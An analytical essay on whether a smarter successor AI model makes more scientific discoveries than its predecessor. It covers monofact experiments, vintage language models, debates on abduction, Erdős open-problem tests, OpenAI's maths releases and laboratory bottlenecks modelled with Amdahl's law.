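Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested the central prediction, that more monofacts lead to more discoveries. In their materials experiment, a model had to name a material's exact formula. It was given the material's chemical elements, its properties, and the positions of its atoms, but not which element was at each position. The training examples came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set.

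OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had sixteen attempts to name each test material after training on one of several sets of equal size. It named 21.3 percent of the materials when the training set had no monofacts, 22.5 percent when half of the examples were monofacts, and 27.8 percent when all of them were.

The genomics experiment used stretches of DNA 200 bases long. The model had to name the single edit that would produce a specified change in regulatory activity across three cell types. The training sets held 20,000 examples for the first stage and 4,000 for the second. Discovery again rose steadily with the monofact rate for both gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen.

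Greater variety in the data does not fully explain the effect. In another materials test, every training set had 10,000 examples from 5,000 element combinations, and discovery still rose with the monofact rate. The relationship disappeared when the model trained on its second-stage data three or five times. In those runs, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, which the theory predicts would weaken the effect.

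However, these success rates overstate how well the model would do in practice, because a chemist looking for an unknown material would not have the positions of its atoms. Without those positions, the model scored 13.9 percent with no monofacts and 20.6 percent with all monofacts. The gain was almost the same as before, so the positions do not explain the trend. The test also counts only exact matches with recorded answers, so a different material with the right properties would be marked wrong.

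These experiments varied the data but kept the model the same, so they don't directly show how a successor would do with its predecessor's data. In the closest test, the researchers let the same trained model reason for longer, and it made more discoveries at every monofact rate. So two systems with identical training data can differ in how much they discover, at least on tasks like these.

### What the limits mean for a successor

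The bounds from Uzunoglu and colleagues, who do not themselves compare a predecessor with a successor, imply that two equally well-calibrated models with the same data have the same ceiling, because the monofact rate, α and β come from the data and the subject. Leakage depends on the model. If the successor reduced it from a half to a tenth, the floor in the example would rise from 0.0087 to 0.0157.

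The successor could also choose more plausible candidates within the frontier. Suppose the predecessor puts half of its unseen statements on the frontier and picks the least plausible candidates there, so that about one in twenty of its unseen statements is true. If the successor puts all of its unseen statements on the frontier and picks the most plausible candidates, about one in two will be true. If each guess takes one experiment to test, the predecessor needs about twenty experiments per discovery and the successor needs about two. These are the extremes the example allows, and a real difference would probably be smaller.

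Good calibration does not rule out this difference, because it only requires a model's probabilities to be right on average within each group of statements the model considers equally likely. A weak model can put plausible candidates and nonsense in the same group and still be calibrated.

The theory's largest omission is repeated search with a checker. The bounds describe a single output. At the floor of 0.0087, a hundred independent outputs have a 58 percent chance of including at least one discovery, and a thousand are almost certain to include one. The predecessor can therefore make up for poor guesses by making more of them, but only where checking takes little effort, as with the base models that need hundreds of attempts. A confirmed discovery can also be added to the training data, which can change the ceiling.

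The ceiling also depends on what people ask for. In the example, about 80 percent of a calibrated model's output would be known facts, which are no use to a scientist looking for new hypotheses. If the scientist could make the model produce only frontier candidates, its calibration error would be at least 0.8, and the ceiling would rise to 0.5, or one discovery in every two outputs.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory does not fit mathematics well. They call a statement obvious when the training data already determine that it is true, but a theorem can follow from known axioms and still take centuries to prove. The theory also assumes that every true statement has some chance of appearing in documents like the ones in the training data. This assumption fits the next entry in a materials database better than it fits a new theory that changes how scientists describe the world.

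### Models trained only on old text

Vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date, could test whether bigger discoveries can be made from existing texts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, cite his question as one reason to build vintage models. Researchers could also test the value of a better learner directly by training a weaker and a stronger model on the same old text and counting how many later discoveries each one reaches.

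No published result comes close to that yet. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already fifteen years old by then. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the 1942 patent for xerography, but report no attempts to reach them.

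They tested whether vintage models could learn to program, a skill that no book in the corpus describes. The models saw a few examples of Python functions and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Vintage models improved slowly but steadily with more training computation, but stayed far behind modern models of the same design, whose training text included code. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the vintage model talkie saw a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet and wrote the one that shifts it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is some evidence that larger models can go further beyond their corpus, but a larger training run can also include more text, so the models compared may not have had the same data.

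To measure how much the old corpus hurts performance, Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the average gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects account for much of the rest.

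Michael Hla has built smaller models with earlier cutoff dates. The model card *GPT-1905*, published under the name mhla, describes one with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. Its corpus covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A similar model, GPT-1900, has an earlier cutoff. The card reports training details and one measure of prediction error, but no attempt to rediscover any physics.

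These corpora are small, which makes failure hard to interpret. A vintage model might miss a discovery because the text does not support it, or because the model is too weak to make it. Chinchilla's corpus was over five times as large as talkie's and 35 times as large as GPT-1905's. In April 2026, talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. They hoped to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) that summer, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. Models also learn less per token from old books when software transcribes them. With conventional transcription software, a model achieves only 30 percent of the performance it would get from human transcriptions with the same computation, although simple cleaning raises this to 70 percent.

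Success could be misleading as well, because facts from after the cutoff can leak into the corpus. If a few passages about relativity leaked in, a model could repeat the theory without having discovered it. A document may carry the wrong date, a later editor may have added a footnote to an old book, or modern transcription software may insert recent facts by mistake. An earlier version of talkie contained facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training may also introduce later facts, since Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

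Hints in prompts are harder to remove, because the person who writes the prompt knows the answer. In an example from Bubeck and colleagues, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found them himself, and the model did not have access to his paper. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca, who knew which warm-up would be useful, first gave it a simpler version of the equation without the black hole. The model solved that and then the original, without being told the answer.

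Uzunoglu and colleagues tested stronger hints by giving their materials model some or all of an explanation that Claude Opus 5 had written with access to the correct formula. A quarter of the explanation made no difference, half raised the success rate from 27.8 percent to 56.4 percent, and the full explanation raised it to 97.3 percent. A fair historical test would therefore need either prompts written by someone who does not know what the model is supposed to find or the same neutral prompt for every problem.

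### Can a language model make the leap to a new theory?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not pass Hassabis's test even with perfect data. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot perform the kind of abduction that produces a theory's starting assumptions.

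Zahavy's case study is general relativity. Before Einstein, the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Experiments had also shown that gravitational mass and inertial mass agree to about one part in a billion. A system that searched for patterns in the data would have found nothing seriously wrong with Newton's theory. Einstein couldn't have deduced his assumptions either, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. In Zahavy's account, he found them by drawing on physical experience, which a model trained on text lacks. For example, he imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity.

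If this history is right, it is a problem for premise 3. Einstein did not need a new experiment to form his theory, and its first success was explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier. Observations of starlight bending near the Sun came only after he published. At least once, then, a major theory and some of the evidence for it came from existing knowledge. Zahavy doubts whether a language model could have done the same.

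Zahavy's concessions also leave room for a successor to have an advantage. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's physical assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy believes that current systems can in principle find such errors. An AI that saved Einstein those two years would have had a research advantage without inventing any assumptions.

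Language models also seem able to perform some kinds of abduction. Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, already tests part of abduction. *EpiphaNet* also treats the open-ended form of Swanson's method, which works entirely on text, as abduction because it produces a new hypothesis.

A case from Bubeck and colleagues is closer to laboratory science. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro a figure from an experiment his laboratory had done several years earlier. Immune cells grown with 2-deoxy-D-glucose, a compound that resembles sugar, had produced more of an inflammatory cell type, and the laboratory had not worked out why. GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism that distinguished the compound's effect on the cells' energy supply from its effect on how they attach sugars to proteins, and suggested adding the sugar mannose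 to separate the two. It also correctly predicted the outcome of a related, unpublished experiment. Unutmaz found the explanation valuable and not obvious, but he is the only judge of that, and his laboratory still has to do several of the proposed experiments before it can publish.

This fits Peirce's description of abduction, but GPT-5 Pro used concepts that biologists already had. Zahavy could reply that Einstein's achievement was to create new concepts. Zahavy's argument is more convincing in this narrower form, and the record so far is consistent with it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It lists AI systems that predict protein structures and the weather, and one that found a candidate formula for the concentration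 of dark matter, but it has only a question mark in the space for a mathematical framework invented by AI.

Shalyt and colleagues think AI cannot ask the right questions or find principles that can guide a new theory, but they do not treat this as a fixed limit. They attribute the field's recent focus on prediction to human incentives and practical choices, so the lack of frameworks invented by AI may partly reflect what people have tried to build. A successor could have a large advantage at finding solutions and equations even if it never invented a framework.

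Hassabis's test would not quite settle the dispute with Zahavy, because its corpus ends too late. Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907 and included an early version of general relativity in a review he wrote that year. A complete corpus up to 1911 would already contain the leap that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot make, though an English-only corpus like talkie's might lack it, since Einstein wrote in German. A corpus ending in 1906 would be a better test because it could include special relativity but not the idea about falling.

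## Do newer models solve open problems that older ones could not?

Mathematics allows a more direct test than old physics books, because researchers can give two models the same unsolved problem and see which one solves it. A proof needs no laboratory, every model can have the same published literature, and a computer can check the answer. If greater intelligence gives a research advantage in any field, it should give one in mathematics, but that would not guarantee an advantage in biology.

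The computer check relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters.

### Sixty-eight open problems

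For much of 2026, the evidence came from announcements by AI companies and individual users. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the human help, and how much of the solution was already published. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems. They designed a test to make this comparison for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

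Thomas Bloom, who runs the website where GPT-5 had earlier matched "open" Erdős problems to forgotten solutions, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He picked ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. All the models had the same software and no internet access, and could search the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

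OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra therefore had an advantage over Sol. The test showed no advantage for Sol over GPT-5.5 or for Fable 5.1 over Fable 5, but it could easily have missed one, because a model can improve a great deal and still score zero on problems this hard.

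OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405, more than the $300 budget. The final score therefore compares the models at equal cost, although $300 bought Astra only about half as many tokens as it would have at Sol's prices. During the test, Astra's budget display also showed more money than it had left, which may have affected how it paced its work.

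Two solutions against none could still be luck. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra, but not the other models, further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How tightly can whole numbers be packed if all their subsets have different sums? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
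| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can a graph grow while avoiding a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

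Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The four other models failed in all eight of their attempts at these problems. If each of those attempts had had an even chance of success, all eight would have failed only once in 256 times, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The other three solutions are weaker evidence because nobody knows what Sol would have done with the same extra money.

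The advantage was also narrow. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original run. Astra made two to five full attempts at each of 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

A model can also find a valid argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the solution used. Some of the difference between Sol and Astra could therefore be skill at formalising proofs. This is less likely for problems 74 and 126, because Astra solved both using only elementary methods.

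Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came that month, when OpenAI released proofs by a model it had not made public. Astra had solved five of the 17 and had failed at least once on each of the other twelve. The new total is not comparable with Astra's score of two, because most of the later work did not follow Epoch AI's rules on cost and attempts.

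Scores have risen much faster on problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems of this kind. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025, and that Astra had since reached 97.6 percent. The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after a review that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot account for most of the rise. Astra solved only 3 percent of the open problems on Bloom's list, so success on known problems is a poor guide to success on open ones.

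### Tracing one proof

Problem 548 is the easiest of the five to follow. A graph is a set of points, some joined by links, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points.

For a graph of 100 points and trees of 12 points, the threshold is 500 links. It could hardly be lower, because nine separate clusters of 11 points, with every pair in a cluster joined, have 495 links but contain no 12-point tree. Mathematicians already had an easy proof that twice the threshold is enough, and had proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

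Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. For every possible ordering of the n points, it counts the points joined to the first one. If the graph has m links, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, because either end of a link can come first, and the other n − 1 points can then be arranged in (n − 1)! orders.

The second count gives an upper limit on the same total. Astra used induction, a method that builds from smaller cases to larger ones, to show that the total is at most C + (k − 2)n!. Here C is the number of cases in which the stretch of the line from the front to the joined point contains a copy of the tree with its root at the front. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, C is zero, and so:

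2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more links than that must therefore contain the tree, as Erdős and Sós conjectured.

Counting in two ways and induction are both textbook methods. The new part seems to be the choice of what to count and the inequality that makes the induction work. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but warn that experts have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions, so someone may still find a close precedent.

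If the proof has no overlooked precedent, mathematicians in 1962 already had the methods it needs and lacked only the idea, as in Swanson's fish-oil case. The other solutions may depend more on recent work. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and says it will take time to establish how it relates to the substantial existing research.

### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI's announcements cover more famous problems than Epoch AI's test but are harder to interpret, because OpenAI chooses which problems its models attempt and which results it publishes.

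In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from the Astra model, with Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried and failed to solve other major problems but did not say how many. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A Lean check cannot reveal this because it only establishes that a proof is valid.

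*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. The result concerns non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that rearrangements of finite sets cannot closely approximate. The comparison is informal, and the people who tried the older models already knew that a proof existed. Still, it suggests that part of Astra's apparent advantage came from being the first model someone tried on the problem.

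In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) made a much larger claim, that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's system produced the proof, and the company published it with a Lean version. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens.

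Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but have so far learned little from its 166 pages. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, adds that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on a related problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this but says it began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. Even a rumour can help a researcher, because it shows where effort is likely to succeed.

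The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The release contains about one family of results for every eleven problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of the results came from one copy of the model answering one prompt, without the enormous effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

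About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

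Checking these manuscripts will be slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one of those had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A proof generated in three hours may therefore take longer to confirm, unless Lean checks it. Mathematicians' time limits this work in the same way that clinical trials limit literature-based discovery.

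Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Another developer could then run an older model on all 4,000 problems and find out how much of the newer model's success the older one could not match.

### What else changes between models?

A newer model that solves more problems is not necessarily more intelligent, because its developers change several things at once.

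A newer model's success could come from a later knowledge cutoff, which gives it access to more recent papers. Epoch AI lists June 2026 as the latest published cutoff among the models it has tested. The shared library stops at 2022, so it does not supply the recent papers that a model with an earlier cutoff lacks. Recent papers are less likely to explain Astra's success on problems 74 and 126, because the proofs are elementary.

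Post-training is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained Astra on more proofs, more Lean code or more problems written by hired mathematicians, the model could have become better at solving problems in this field without reasoning better in general. Elementary proofs do not count against this explanation, because practice helps with elementary methods too.

The amount of computing power can also differ between attempts. Epoch AI gave every model the same $300, whereas OpenAI ran 10,000 copies of its model on Navier–Stokes. Without a similar attempt by an older model, nobody can tell how much of that result came from the model rather than the scale of the search.

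Tools probably matter less in Epoch AI's test because every model had the same ones. In an earlier test on open conjectures about number sequences, neither the offline library nor the extra features for managing long tasks affected accuracy.

A clean comparison would use two models that differ only in size or training method. Both would have learned from the same human-written text, with the same knowledge cutoff, practice problems and kind of feedback. They would attempt a list of open problems fixed in advance, with the same prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts, and the researchers would publish every failure. The list would also include some easier problems so that a weaker model could score above zero.

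First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, partly solves this problem. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published, so every problem was solvable and the answers were not available to any model. Thirty expert referees judged submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. However, referees have to judge the submissions of each new system, and the systems tested had not learned from the same corpus.

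A company choosing a model for research can compare models with different post-training, because it doesn't need to know why the newer one solves more problems. Researchers testing premise 1 have to keep human knowledge equal. They could still let the successor practise on problems it had generated itself and checked in Lean, but not on problems from hired experts, because those would add new human knowledge.

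### Scientific tasks outside mathematics

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025), which came out before any of these results, found a less impressive trend in other sciences. Its Scientific Discovery Evaluation contains 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, drawn from 43 kinds of research task, such as planning how to make a molecule or working out its structure from a spectrum. The best scores in the four fields ranged from 60 to 75 percent, while GPT-5 scored 86 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions that do not come from research projects.

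One of Song and colleagues' comparisons is fairly close to a controlled one. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share a base model, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. R1 did better in all four fields. In judging whether a molecule meets a set of rules of thumb for oral drugs, V3.1 was 65 percent accurate and R1 was 100 percent accurate. Better use of the same pretraining therefore helped here as well as in mathematics.

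Longer reasoning brought diminishing gains. When Song and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high, its score rose from 53 to 60 percent in chemistry but changed by no more than two points in the other fields. Larger versions of GPT-5 beat smaller ones in every field. But GPT-5 was only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and it was clearly worse on eight of the 43 tasks.

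Models from different developers also tended to fail on the same questions. Song and colleagues compared the best models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8, where 1 means the scores rose and fell exactly together. On 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks (a type of porous material), all four models made the same mistake four times.

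Song and colleagues suspect that similar pretraining data causes these shared failures. This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, since it suggests that models trained on the same text have the same gaps. The scores may also rise and fall together because some questions are harder for every model, but that would not explain identical wrong answers as well. The gaps are not entirely fixed. GPT-5 Pro, which costs twelve times as much as GPT-5 and reasons for longer, correctly answered nine of the 86 hardest questions that every other model got wrong.

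Song and colleagues also gave models eight longer projects, in which a model proposes a candidate, receives a result from a simulation or other computer check, and tries again. In one project, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million metal compounds within 100 suggestions, even though no model did well on questions about such compounds. In another, on planning multi-step chemical syntheses, the older GPT-4o beat GPT-5, largely because GPT-5 wrote more invalid molecules. A successor can therefore do worse than its predecessor on one research task even when it does better on others.

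The newest models in this evaluation are from GPT-5's generation, and no scores for Astra or the Claude Fable models seem to have appeared. The plateau may already be out of date, since Astra solved open mathematical problems only months later. But Song and colleagues found that reasoning improvements designed for coding and mathematics barely helped in many of their projects, so progress on proofs, which a computer can check during training, may not carry over to chemistry.

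## How much does waiting for experiments limit a smarter researcher?

Unlike a mathematical proof, an idea in biology or chemistry can't be confirmed until someone grows the cells or makes the molecule and measures what happens. If premise 4 is right that greater intelligence does not make experiments run faster, this waiting time limits how much a successor can gain by thinking faster.

### What reading cannot supply

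Some facts are missing from the literature because nobody has measured them. Bacteria can pass DNA directly to one another (conjugation), and biologists have not known for 70 years what triggers it. Tiago Costa, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI system Co-Scientist. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, he says that it proposed five hypotheses and that testing the highest-ranked one would take many months. More reading would not remove that wait. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that recorded data mostly show what occurs together, whereas scientists often need to know what happens when they change something. Michael Faraday, for example, found electromagnetic induction by experiment, before the equations that describe it existed.

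Laboratories also have unpublished measurements, especially of things that failed. Suppose twenty laboratories test a useless treatment, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing an effect by accident. On average, one will. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature contains one favourable study and none of the nineteen failures. A clever reader may distrust the study but cannot recover the missing results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that laboratories can give AI systems secure access to old notebooks. That would help a predecessor as well as a successor, because the benefit comes from new text.

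Other knowledge has never been written down. Google DeepMind gives the example of the know-how a scientist needs to get a cell line to grow, which comes from years of practice and failure. Scientists can put some of this knowledge into "skills", which are often plain text files that tell an AI system how to do a task, but they can only include the steps they know they are taking. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, has turned parts of her research process into such files.

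Finally, some systems are too complex to work out from known laws. Duraisamy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to follow them step by step. Taken alone, this is a reason to run a long simulation rather than an experiment. But nobody knows the starting state of every molecule in a cell, and simulations simplify, so somebody has to compare their results with a real cell, as Kelly argued in The Technium. Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which seem less relevant because they concern what a formal system can prove and do not show that any particular question in biology needs a laboratory.

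### The limit on speed

Suppose a human scientist's project takes 100 days, 40 for thinking and 60 for laboratory work. A predecessor that thinks ten times faster than the scientist needs 4 days for the thinking, so the project takes 64 days. A successor that thinks a hundred times faster than the scientist needs 0.4 days, so the project takes 60.4 days. The successor thinks ten times faster than its predecessor but finishes only 3.6 days earlier.

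In general, if thinking takes a share s of the project and becomes k times faster, the new duration is the untouched share, 1 − s, plus the shortened thinking, s/k. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives:

Speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.4, the speed-up is 1.56 for the predecessor and 1.66 for the successor, and instant thinking would only raise it to 1.67. The result depends heavily on s:

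| Share of thinking (s) | Predecessor (k = 10) | Successor (k = 100) | Successor's speed relative to predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.40 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 50.25 | 5.48 |

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of this table and drug development near the top. AI research is probably somewhere between them, since training runs take computing time.

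The formula holds only if each step starts after the previous one ends. If a system can plan the next experiment while the current one is running, the planning may add no time. In the example, both systems could then finish in about 60 days, and the successor's extra speed would save almost no time. Running experiments in parallel makes that speed matter more, because it shortens the wait. Six ten-day experiments take ten days in total if none depends on another's result. However, this requires six sets of equipment, and a research advantage means more discoveries with the same equipment.

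The formula also assumes a fixed number of experiments, and this assumption matters more. If the successor needed half as many, its project would take 30.4 days instead of 60.4, a far bigger saving than any increase in thinking speed could give. The formula treats the successor as a faster copy of its predecessor, although a smarter system might have ideas that its predecessor never would.

How large is s in real science? The economics blog Noahpinion predicts that AI will shorten the step from experiment to theory at least tenfold, but describes this step as typically short. James Watson and Francis Crick took about a year to work out the structure of DNA once the necessary data existed, and Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot objects. If theory takes one year of a ten-year project, making that year instant speeds up the whole project by a factor of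 only 1.11. In Noahpinion's other example, modern quantum theory took decades longer to arrive, which leaves more time for AI to save. But physicists were doing new experiments throughout those decades, so not all of that time was spent thinking.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses the same limit in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows the economic idea of a marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

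*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the essay, lists five limiting factors. Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody can produce instantly, and some systems are intrinsically complex. People may resist a change or be needed for a project to go ahead. Physical laws also set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

A sceptic could read this as a more detailed version of Kelly's argument. On that reading, the first powerful AI gains most of the benefits intelligence can provide, and each successor adds less. Amodei partly agrees. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum post about his essay, quotes a footnote in which he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while other factors eventually limit the effect. The post objects that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

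Amodei answers the sceptic similarly. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks that over time it "increasingly routes around" them, apart from absolute limits such as physical laws. He therefore forecasts, as quoted in AI for Less Suffering, that powerful AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

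By the speed-up formula, faster thinking alone can make research ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90 percent of the time now, which is implausible for biology. Amodei's tenfold forecast therefore requires AI to cut laboratory time as well, through fewer failed experiments, more work in parallel or faster instruments. He seems to have this in mind, since he describes AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". If he is right, a successor would gain more from finding ways around delays that its predecessor had to accept than from thinking faster. The tenfold figure is his estimate, though, and no measurement yet supports it.

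### Google's co-scientist and the missing tails

A case from Imperial College London separates the time needed to find a hypothesis from the time needed to confirm it. It concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which carries its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues study cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of bacterial DNA that can build heads but not tails. A head without a tail cannot infect anything, yet cf-PICIs occur in many species of bacteria. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports the laboratory's finding that the heads take tails from unrelated phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

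Before publishing, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents built on Google's Gemini models propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the laboratory's answer. The BBC headlined its story *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis in two days, but the scientists spent their years both finding the answer and proving it. Accounts of those years also differ. Imperial College London dates the discovery of cf-PICIs to 2023, but Penadés told The Cognitive Revolution that his group had found the family ten or twelve years earlier and had worked for a few years on how it spreads.

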